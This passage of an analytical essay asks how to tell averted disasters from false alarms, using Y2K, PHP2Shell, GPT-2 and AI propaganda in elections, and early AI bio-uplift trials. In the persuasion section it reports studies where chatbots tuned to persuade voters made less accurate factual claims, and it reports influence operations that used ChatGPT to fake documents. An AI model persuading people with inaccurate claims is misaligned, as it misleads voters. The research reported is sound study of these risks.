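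A loose match between a forecast and an event can look exact in hindsight. In the scenario, a company and the government sideline individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, arguing that the political logic was the same. That may be right, but few readers would have said beforehand that the passage predicted a ban on an entire company.

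Graders can also change what they are measuring after the fact. The AI 2027 team's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research got a grade of 17 percent, which Second Thoughts first took to mean that the speed-up had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. Kokotajlo replied that the team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story, and that in his view progress had roughly followed the predicted slope from that lower starting point. Both the starting point and the later value were the team's educated guesses, so no outsider could check the grade.

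People who grade their own forecasts have a reason to be generous, and the AI 2027 team admits that it may have been subconsciously biased when choosing the numbers for its model. Yet *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, gave the scenario a better grade than the team did, judging progress in 2025 to be only about a month behind it. Outside opinions can also rely on the team's grades. For example, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts and cited the team's own grade of 70 to 90 percent.

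A better safeguard is for graders to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this in grading a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the other four as unsettled.

The AI 2027 team also made its forecasts clearer in August 2026 by having them all assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Until then, some members had allowed for government action and others hadn't. The new rule makes the forecasts easier to compare, but nobody can score them if companies or governments slow down, as the team is urging them to.

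## Telling an averted disaster from a false alarm

The AI 2027 team wants companies and governments to slow AI development. If they do and no catastrophe follows, the team's supporters will say the slowdown prevented one, and its critics will say none was coming. The lack of a catastrophe would fit both views, as with the repaired flaw in OpenBSD.

People who mistake an averted disaster for a false alarm may skip the precautions next time, while people who make the opposite mistake will keep taking precautions that achieve nothing.

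### Four tests

The most useful test is to compare places that acted on the warning with places that did not. Suppose researchers warn 1,000 hospitals about a flaw in their software, and 800 repair it. Over the next year, attackers break into 2 of the 800 (0.25 percent) and 10 of the other 200 (5 percent). If the two groups are otherwise alike, attackers would have broken into about 40 of the 800 without the repair, so the warning prevented about 38 break-ins.

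Now suppose attackers break into none of the 200 unrepaired hospitals. If the true break-in rate for such hospitals were 1.5 percent, the chance of seeing no break-ins would be only about 5 percent (0.985 to the 200th power). The rate is therefore probably lower, and the repair probably prevented no more than about 12 break-ins among the 800. This result limits how large the averted disaster could have been, but it can't prove that the warning was false.

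This comparison misleads if the groups differ in other ways, for example because the hospitals that ignored the warning are too small to interest attackers. It also misleads if other people's precautions protect those who took none, as happens when an unvaccinated child attends a school where nearly everyone else is vaccinated.

Near misses also help distinguish an averted disaster from a false alarm. Precautions rarely catch everything, so a real danger usually does some small-scale damage. A few failures in places where people forgot to prepare are evidence that the danger was real, though they are weak evidence of how far it would have spread.

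Readers can also check whether anyone has shown that the harm could happen as the warning described, and that the precaution would have stopped it. Researchers can often show both in a laboratory, without waiting for a disaster.

The hardest test is to ask what would have happened without the warning. People repair many things soon after they break. If they would have fixed the problem quickly and cheaply, the warning prevented only an inconvenience.

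### Y2K

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s experts warned that this "Y2K" bug could disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic. The research company Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the United States alone spent roughly $100 billion. Then 1 January 2000 passed with little trouble, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

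The Y2K bug was real. In 1997, a Michigan grocery store sued its supplier because its cash registers kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also set a test computer's clock forward and see what failed.

Some faults remained after the repairs. In Britain, thousands of HSBC card machines stopped working on 28 December 1999 because they checked dates four days ahead. A Pentagon system for processing spy satellite data was down for a few hours. The worst known case was in Sheffield, where software miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

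Sceptics of the Y2K warnings compared places that had prepared thoroughly with places that had not. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that countries that had done much less, such as Italy, had not suffered noticeably more. In the United States, fewer than a third of schools had their essential systems ready by September 1999, and some 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing. Yet on the first working day of 2000, the US Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, which was close to normal.

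The usual reply is that these places used software that others had repaired. An Italian office running Microsoft or IBM products benefited from American engineers' work. Countries that started late could also copy the methods of those that started early, and many of them depended less on computers.

This is a good explanation for schools and small businesses, which mostly bought standard software. It is less convincing for government departments and large companies, which often ran custom programs. If those programs had been as fragile as the gloomiest forecasts implied, the countries that neglected them should have had more visible trouble.

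Quiggin thought many organisations would have done better to wait and repair whatever failed. That would have worked for a cash register, since everyone notices when it stops, but would have been a bad plan for the laboratory in Sheffield, whose computer kept producing believable but wrong results until May.

People on both sides had a stake in how the outcome was judged. Martyn Thomas argued in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the repairs had averted serious failures. He had led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, and consultants earned a great deal from the bug. Governments that had spent little on repairs were equally keen to say that this had been wise.

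There is strong evidence that the bug was real and that repairs prevented many failures, especially in the old, custom-built systems of banks, insurers and governments, but only weak evidence that they prevented a general collapse, because too many unprepared places came through well. The warning was therefore right about the kind of harm and its timing, but its most dramatic versions probably overstated its size. Whether the world spent too much is harder to say, since some of the money also bought computers that companies would have needed within a few years.

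### The European review of alleged false alarms

Y2K is one case, and people on either side can choose others that suit them. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to be more systematic in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a report by the European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation or other experts had called false alarms, and judged only four of them to be real ones:

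- swine flu in the United States in 1976
- the artificial sweetener saccharin
- food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs in food
- southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a supposed risk and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary. They rejected most of the 88 cases because the risk turned out to be real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had acted. In other cases, the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

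Swine flu is an unusually clear case because it had a good comparison group. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population. The epidemic never came, even though the other four-fifths of Americans and nearly everyone abroad were unvaccinated, so the vaccine couldn't have been what stopped it. The vaccine also caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, in about one in every 100,000 people who received it.

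Research into the mechanism showed that the cancer warning about saccharin was a false alarm. Rats that ate large amounts of saccharin developed bladder tumours, so from 1977 the United States required a warning on products containing it. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process that occurs in rats but not in people, and the United States dropped the requirement in 2000.

The main objection to the review is that its criteria favour precaution. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless, so a costly rule against a risk that doesn't exist may stay in the "unsettled" group for decades and never count as a false alarm. A warning that governments ignored can't count as a false alarm either, even if it was completely wrong. The review also doesn't count a rule as a false alarm if the risk was real but too small to justify the rule's cost.

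Hansen and Tickner started from a list of accusations, so their figure of four out of 88 measures how often the accusers were right by a strict standard. People sometimes misquote it as a false alarm rate, but measuring how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary would require a complete list of precautions. The tornado figure of 0.76 is a false alarm rate because it came from every tornado warning issued in a year.

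The review firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that people often call something a false alarm before the evidence justifies it. It doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Counting the unsettled cases as false alarms would give a much higher number from the same list, but that would be just as unfair.

### PHP2Shell

A recent case involves AI directly. PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server. The flaws had been in the language since at least 2012, according to *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026).

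PHP's security team had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, the team disagreed about how to fix it, and the work stalled. In 2026 the security company Calif began another audit under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working attack, according to Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The flaw, which experts had considered minor, became an emergency once researchers using an AI model showed how to exploit it.

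The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, helped large web hosts prepare their repairs privately so they would be safe before attackers learned of the flaws. The plan partly failed. The foundation accused Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of free software, of releasing the repairs before the agreed time (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Separately, a forum user who didn't know about the restrictions leaked the news (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

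Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks had justified acting before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports didn't hold up. Lorenc also said that, after a researcher told him something was coming in PHP, his team independently found the same problem in one night using a leading AI model and a very simple request. If so, attackers with a similar hint might have found it too, and secrecy could not have protected anyone for long.

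Many people expected a disaster. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, who compared the moment to the start of March 2020 and wondered about "internet lockdowns in a couple of months". The American and British cybersecurity agencies urged organisations to disconnect any system they couldn't repair immediately. Finland took government websites offline, and some Japanese banks and airlines suspended services.

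The news came just after a record week for software flaws. Ward reports that the US government's public database added 5,461 in the week of 12 October, more than 15 times the weekly average in 2020. That number helps explain the alarm, but most of these flaws matter only to specialists, and a count of published flaws can't show that attacks were rising.

### What happened to the sites nobody repaired

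The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell by 22 October, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

Meanwhile, very few servers had the fix. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of more than 41 million internet-facing services running affected versions and about 1 million running a fixed one, which would leave about 98 percent exposed. The real share may be lower, because suppliers often add a fix to an older version without changing the version number.

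Troy Hunt, who runs a well-known service that tells people whether their data has leaked, wrote on 27 October that "the foretold apocalypse didn't eventuate" (*Weekly Update 527*, 2026). He didn't think the response deserved all the credit, because a huge number of sites that owners had "left to rot" had also survived. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers should have taken over those sites whatever everyone else did.

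It is a strong argument against the idea that a week of frantic repairs prevented an immediate wave of attacks. The broken embargo also counts against that idea. If only a few hours' head start had protected the web, the leak should have led to a disaster.

But neglected sites are a poor comparison group in one respect, because their owners may not notice a break-in for months. Hunt also wrote less than a week after the repairs came out, and two days later Greig (2026) described confirmed attacks in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful break-ins. Another company, Dream, reported 24 compromised firewalls, two of which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

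Most of the attacks Dream found took place on 23 and 24 October, before Hunt wrote. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruders had only left themselves a way to return, so a count of visible damage would have missed nearly all of the break-ins. Dream's account is one company's analysis, though, and two security companies have retracted early claims about PHP2Shell. Sophos had reported a successful attack, and Unit 42 had said that an attack on a European government agency was connected to PHP (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

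The neglected sites may also have benefited from other people's caution, much as Italian offices did in 1999. The security companies Calif and Trail of Bits built working attacks but did not publish them, and most of the attacks in circulation did not work on normally configured servers. If either company had published its attack on the first day, the sites nobody had repaired might have fared much worse.

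Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, gave the response more credit, saying that telling the large hosts first had probably prevented a number of break-ins. He wrote that the embargo had "largely held", which is generous given the leaks. But he admitted that he had expected mass hacking, and said people had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, also thought defenders had been lucky so far, and hoped his readers had used the hype to get support for urgent repairs.

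Ward worries that successful repairs go unnoticed. He counted 5,610 stories published by CNN, Fox News, NPR and USA Today in the eight days after PHP2Shell became public, and only nine mentioned it or the week's other major flaws. He found the same pattern in 2017, when none of the national outlets he tracked reported that the makers of Struts, a tool for building websites, had repaired a serious flaw. Two months later, attackers used the flaw to steal the personal data of 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit bureau that had not installed the repair, and that theft was widely reported.

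Equifax shows what can happen to a company that ignores a repair, but Ward chose it because it ended badly. Many other companies may have ignored the same repair without trouble. His figures explain why the public seldom hears about averted disasters, but they can't show that PHP2Shell was one. Mowshowitz's comparison with Y2K has a similar weakness. He wrote that both could have gone very badly if people had not done the work, which is the point in dispute.

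The question was still open in December. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether it had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". Neither description fits well, because the people who raised the alarm had made several different claims:

| Claim | Verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use the flaws to break into servers | Correct | Firm: several companies recorded successful break-ins |
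| Mass hacking would follow within days | Wrong on timing, and perhaps on size | Fairly firm: millions of attempts, few known successes |
| Repairs and secrecy prevented a much larger wave | Unproven | Weak either way: the comparison group is poorly observed and had some protection |

Installing the repair was still reasonable for most organisations, because losing a server would have been much worse than the work of installing it. Taking a bank's services offline is harder to justify in hindsight, but on 21 October nobody outside a few companies knew how difficult the flaws were to use.

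Later events could make the third verdict more certain. If someone publishes a reliable attack and criminals then take over many neglected sites, the early repairs at the large hosts will look much more valuable. But if such an attack circulates for months and the neglected sites still suffer little harm, Hunt's argument will be much stronger than it was after six days.

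## Warnings about machine-written propaganda, from GPT-2 to the 2026 elections

OpenAI's warning about its text generator GPT-2 is easier to judge than the one about PHP2Shell, because OpenAI later released the model. The company withheld the full version in February 2019 but published it that November, and anyone has been able to download it since. Any harm as serious as the headlines suggested has therefore had ample opportunity to appear.

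### What OpenAI said, and what the headlines said

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word using the text of 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more. On a subject well covered in that text, such as Brexit, about half its outputs were reasonable. OpenAI listed four possible malicious uses of such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

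OpenAI warned about what could happen and took a precaution, but it gave no date, probability or estimate of the damage. It called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

The Guardian's headline that day, reproduced in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, attributed the words "too dangerous" to the model's creators, but the announcement does not contain them. Wired left out the "may" and wrote of a text generator "That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", according to a news round-up by OPLIN, an Ohio library network. Critics who say that Anthropic repeated the GPT-2 pattern with Mythos usually have the headlines' version in mind.

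OpenAI contributed to the confusion. The Next Web reported that the company had emailed selected journalists in advance, and that half of the email was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI later explained that it had not concluded that GPT-2 was dangerous but had not been sure it was safe, and that it was worried about text generators as a whole.

Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff and other AI researchers for *The Artefacts of Intelligence* and learned that the staff had several motives for withholding GPT-2. A senior employee recalled colleagues urging him not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. But he also said that withholding it was partly symbolic. OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to caution before models became more powerful, and to shape the discussion before Google released something similar.

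### The objections from researchers

Many language researchers were annoyed that OpenAI withheld GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, took the danger more seriously. He told The Verge that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible text that would drown out everyone else.

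Other researchers joked that they too had made a breakthrough too dangerous to share, according to The Lowdown Blog (2019). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could spread fake news. His joke had a serious argument behind it, that people already produced lies easily, so a machine that produced more of them might change little.

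EFF, an American digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for publishing a list of risks without a rigorous assessment and for letting a few journalists try the full model before researchers could. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which a security researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker fixes it. No company can issue a fix for fake news, so a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

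An open letter in the online magazine The Gradient compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, arguing that Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows photographs can be altered. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, defended the decision to withhold the full model. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Mitchell, a computer scientist, called the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought but found the model's text astoundingly humanlike.

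### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI had no release schedule at first. According to MIT Technology Review, it revised its original position in May and adopted what it called a "staged release". It then published larger and larger versions of the model. Their size is measured in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Readers' average credibility score (1–10) |
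|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no figure |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained to write fake news. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team at first withheld the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who asked, because it thought they needed the model to build defences.

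In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and intended to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him for free. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and to a safety researcher, who persuaded him that the precedent he would set by publishing mattered more than the model itself. His copy turned out to be much worse than the original.

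Two graduate students at Brown University published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in August, after one of them had wanted to study the model but could not get access. In September the software company Salesforce released a model that was easier to steer and slightly larger than GPT-2. Other companies, including Hugging Face and Nvidia, built similar models but withheld them.

Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed malicious users by about four to seven months. That benefit was small, but OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, since it was not yet selling the model. An OpenAI employee told him that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to publish GPT-2 in full.

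### What OpenAI measured

This warning is better documented than most because OpenAI asked outside researchers to test its fears. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. The result is impressive, but a person had picked the most readable articles. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the first of these tests, the researchers chose three or four out of every 20. Someone running a propaganda campaign could do the same, but would still need staff to make the selection.

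Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain later tested the models without a human editor. For each model, they gave 200 readers a different story each, cleaned up only by software, and asked how believable, accurate and clear it was. The table above gives the averages. The difference between the two largest models was small enough to be due to chance, and OpenAI cited it as a reason to release the largest.

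These scores can't show that GPT-2 wrote as credibly as a journalist, because the second experiment included no real articles. All the stories also began from the same sentence about a North Korean cargo ship. One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

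OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but thought this was too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose a website checks 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It will catch 950 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 4,950 human-written ones, so 84 percent of the flagged articles will have human authors. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the minimum OpenAI thought a working system would need, that share would fall to about 9 percent.

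The evidence on misuse was the most reassuring. OpenAI monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They also thought press coverage had prompted the discussions, so the publicity around the warning may have given some people the idea of misusing the model.

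Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that forums are a poor place to look for spies, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, demonstrated a misuse of GPT-2 by using a version of it to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on health insurance in Idaho, more than half of all the comments received. He then told the officials and withdrew the comments. In a separate test, people did no better than chance at telling such comments from human ones. Weiss showed that one person could swamp a consultation, but few people seem to have copied him.

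Sam Altman later said that the fears about GPT-2 had been misplaced, and he seems to have been right about that particular model. No known wave of propaganda followed its full release. OpenAI's earlier precaution of withholding the full model can't explain this, because the model was public by then. But OpenAI had been worried about text generators in general, and better ones soon followed.

### More machine-written text

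*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) tested how well people could tell true tweets from false ones when some were written by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and others by real people. Participants were slightly worse at spotting GPT-3's false tweets than human ones but better at recognising its true ones, so a model that writes clearly can help health agencies inform people as well as help propagandists mislead them.

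*Machine-Made Media* (2023) used a detector to measure how many of 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites were machine-written. In January 2022, the share was 0.39 percent at the average misinformation site and 0.88 percent at the average mainstream site. By May 2023, it had risen by 474 percent at misinformation sites and by 57 percent at mainstream ones.

The share of machine-written articles on the average misinformation site rose by 474 percent, but only to about 2.2 percent, well short of the flood that Howard feared. Detectors also make mistakes, and when the true share is this small, false alarms can badly distort the estimate. The researchers also searched for phrases such as "as an AI language model", which a chatbot writes when it declines a request or explains its limits. This cruder method is harder to dispute, and it found 570 articles that evidently nobody had read before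 publishing.

The number of articles published does not show how many people read them, a point central to *Misinformation reloaded?* by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023). They argued that the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, and that most of it reached a small minority who were looking for it. Making more would therefore have little effect, they said, because misinformation is limited mainly by demand. They also doubted that better quality would matter much, since people who want to believe a story will accept a crude fake.

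Suppose a man reads 100 political posts a week, of which five are false. If propagandists produce ten times as many false posts, he still reads only 100. He will see more false ones only if the new posts displace others in his feed, which depends on what he clicks on, whom he follows and how the website ranks posts.

### The 2024 elections

Many experts expected AI to do serious damage in 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts in which misinformation and disinformation ranked as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had told the Associated Press he expected a tsunami of misinformation, though he said he could not prove it.

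In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. A political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

Later counts found far fewer election deepfakes than the warnings had suggested. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 that Wired had collected from around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2024). Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, had used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from their government.

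Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to any of the other 39 without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. One of the supposed deepfakes, a video accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, used a hired actor. This supports the point behind LeCun's joke, though a few hundred dollars per fake matters more to someone who wants to make thousands of them.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, monitored elections as they happened. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), it identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections, 16 of them in Britain. It found no sign that they had changed a result. After the American election in November, it again found no evidence that such content had measurably affected the outcome, but cautioned that researchers lacked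 the data to be sure. It also worried that voters would begin to doubt genuine recordings.

Meta reported similar results on its own platforms, where AI-made content was less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers are less likely to catch a good fake. Wired's collection also contains only the fakes that somebody noticed. But a fake that swayed a national election would have had to reach many people, and it is hard to see how journalists could have missed dozens of them.

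### The 2026 midterms

AI-made campaign material was no longer rare by the 2026 midterms. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in those elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90 percent of the ads.

The figure measures what campaigns paid to show the ads, not what they spent on deceiving people. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to an invented monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The multiple of 3,000 depends as much on the 2024 total as on the 2026 one. It implies that the 2024 total was only about $60,000, and the 2024 count may have missed some ads.

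Disclosure is a better clue to deception, though an imperfect one. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, of which more than 70 percent had no label disclosing this. A missing label may well mislead viewers when a video shows a senator giving a speech that never happened, but not when it is a cartoon of the senator riding a dinosaur. To measure deception, researchers would have to show people the ads and ask what they believed afterwards.

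Foreign governments were using AI too. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

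In May 2024, OpenAI described five earlier campaigns and judged that AI had not noticeably increased the audience of any of them. The Russian campaign of 2026 did better, but much of its success seems to have come from the local staff and the false institution, which are old methods of propaganda. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so campaigns that run downloaded models on their own computers do not appear in its reports.

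No published study has yet isolated the effect of any of this on the midterm vote. The Republicans placed most of the AI-made ads and lost, but that is weak evidence that the ads didn't work, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and might have lost more without the ads.

### Whether a chatbot can change someone's mind

OpenAI's 2019 list was mostly about fake articles and posts, which work by deceiving people. A chatbot can also argue with a voter openly and answer each objection. In 2025, two teams tested how well this works.

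In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models and state their opinions before and after. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

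Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. About two months before the 2024 American election, they had some 2,300 people talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

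These are large effects by the standards of political persuasion, and they count against the view that AI can't matter because people's minds are already made up. But both teams paid participants to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Suppose one voter in 100 does, and the conversation changes the vote of three in 100 of those. The campaign gains 300 votes per million voters. That could decide a very close race, though the opposing campaign can use a chatbot too.

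Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument still holds in a narrower form. They had emphasised that propaganda's influence is limited by whether people choose to pay attention to it. The experiments removed that limit and showed that people can then be persuaded. Hundreds of millions of people now choose to consult chatbots, so a company or government that secretly gave a popular chatbot a political slant would already have an audience.

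### Verdicts on each part of the warning

| Part of the warning | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI makes convincing content cheaply | Partly correct: the best results needed a human editor | Correct | Correct, and extends to video and conversation |
| Use: people use it to mislead the public | Talk and demonstrations, but no known campaign | Correct in kind, but small in scale | Correct: foreign campaigns and unlabelled domestic ads |
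| Effect: it changes how people vote | No sign of it | No measurable effect on a national result | Unknown |

The verdicts on what the models can do are the firmest, because researchers can test this directly. The verdicts on how people use them for propaganda are less certain, because the most skilled users hide their activity. The 2024 verdict on the propaganda's effect is more reliable for ruling out an obvious disaster than for ruling out a shift of a few thousand votes.

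OpenAI was also partly wrong about the kind of harm. It had pictured malicious outsiders producing text in bulk, but the best-known election fakes were recordings and videos, and the biggest spenders in 2026 were American political groups advertising under American law. Its list did not include sexual deepfakes, which have hurt far more identifiable people than election fakes.

### Wrong or early

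People who defend the 2019 alarm say it came too early. That is fair for the warning about use, since influence campaigns adopted language models within about five years. It is too easy an excuse for the warning about effect, because OpenAI gave no date and its supporters could keep saying "not yet" indefinitely.

One way to tell whether the 2019 alarm was early or wrong is to ask what limited the harm from propaganda at the time. If the limit was the cost of writing it, the alarm was early, and the harm should have grown as models became cheap and fluent. If the limit was people's attention and trust, the alarm was wrong about the cause, and better models should have made little difference. By 2024 anyone could produce fluent text for almost nothing, yet the measured effect on elections was still close to zero, which counts against the original fear about the volume of propaganda.

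The 2024 elections count much less against the fear of persuasion, because campaigns that year hardly used chatbots to talk to voters one at a time. Researchers could test that fear in the 2028 presidential election if a campaign agreed to offer its chatbot in some randomly chosen districts and not in others, so that they could compare the official results. A clear difference would mean that people who worried about AI and elections in 2019 were early, though the product that affected votes was not the one OpenAI withheld. If there were no difference even though many voters used the chatbot, it would be hard to keep arguing that the effect on votes was merely late.

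## Warnings about biological weapons and about jobs, checked against trials and employment figures

People could check warnings about machine-written propaganda after an election. Waiting for an attack to check warnings about biological weapons would be too dangerous, so researchers have asked volunteers to attempt harmless versions of the work involved in making such weapons, with and without AI. Warnings about jobs are easier to check because governments measure employment and unemployment every month. In both cases, the outcome is still only partly known.

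### The biological warnings of 2023

In June 2023, researchers at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them information that an attacker could misuse. No group of students worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise couldn't measure what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with the means they already had.

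The following month, Dario Amodei gave a more specific warning to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that people can't find in textbooks or with a search engine, and that chatbots could already supply parts of it, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place. He thought many more people could then carry out large-scale attacks.

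This claim can be checked because it has an event, a condition and a deadline that fell between July 2025 and July 2026. It is about what AI could do, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute it. A trial that gives novices AI models without safeguards is a much better test.

### Early trials with written plans

The research institute RAND published one of the first trials with a comparison group in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Christopher Mouton and colleagues compared the attack plans of 12 teams of three people. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. When experts scored the plans, teams with one chatbot did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with the other did slightly better, but the differences were not significant.

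The trial had so few teams that it could have detected only a very large difference. The chatbots also had their usual safeguards and refused some questions, so the trial did not test what a model without safeguards could do.

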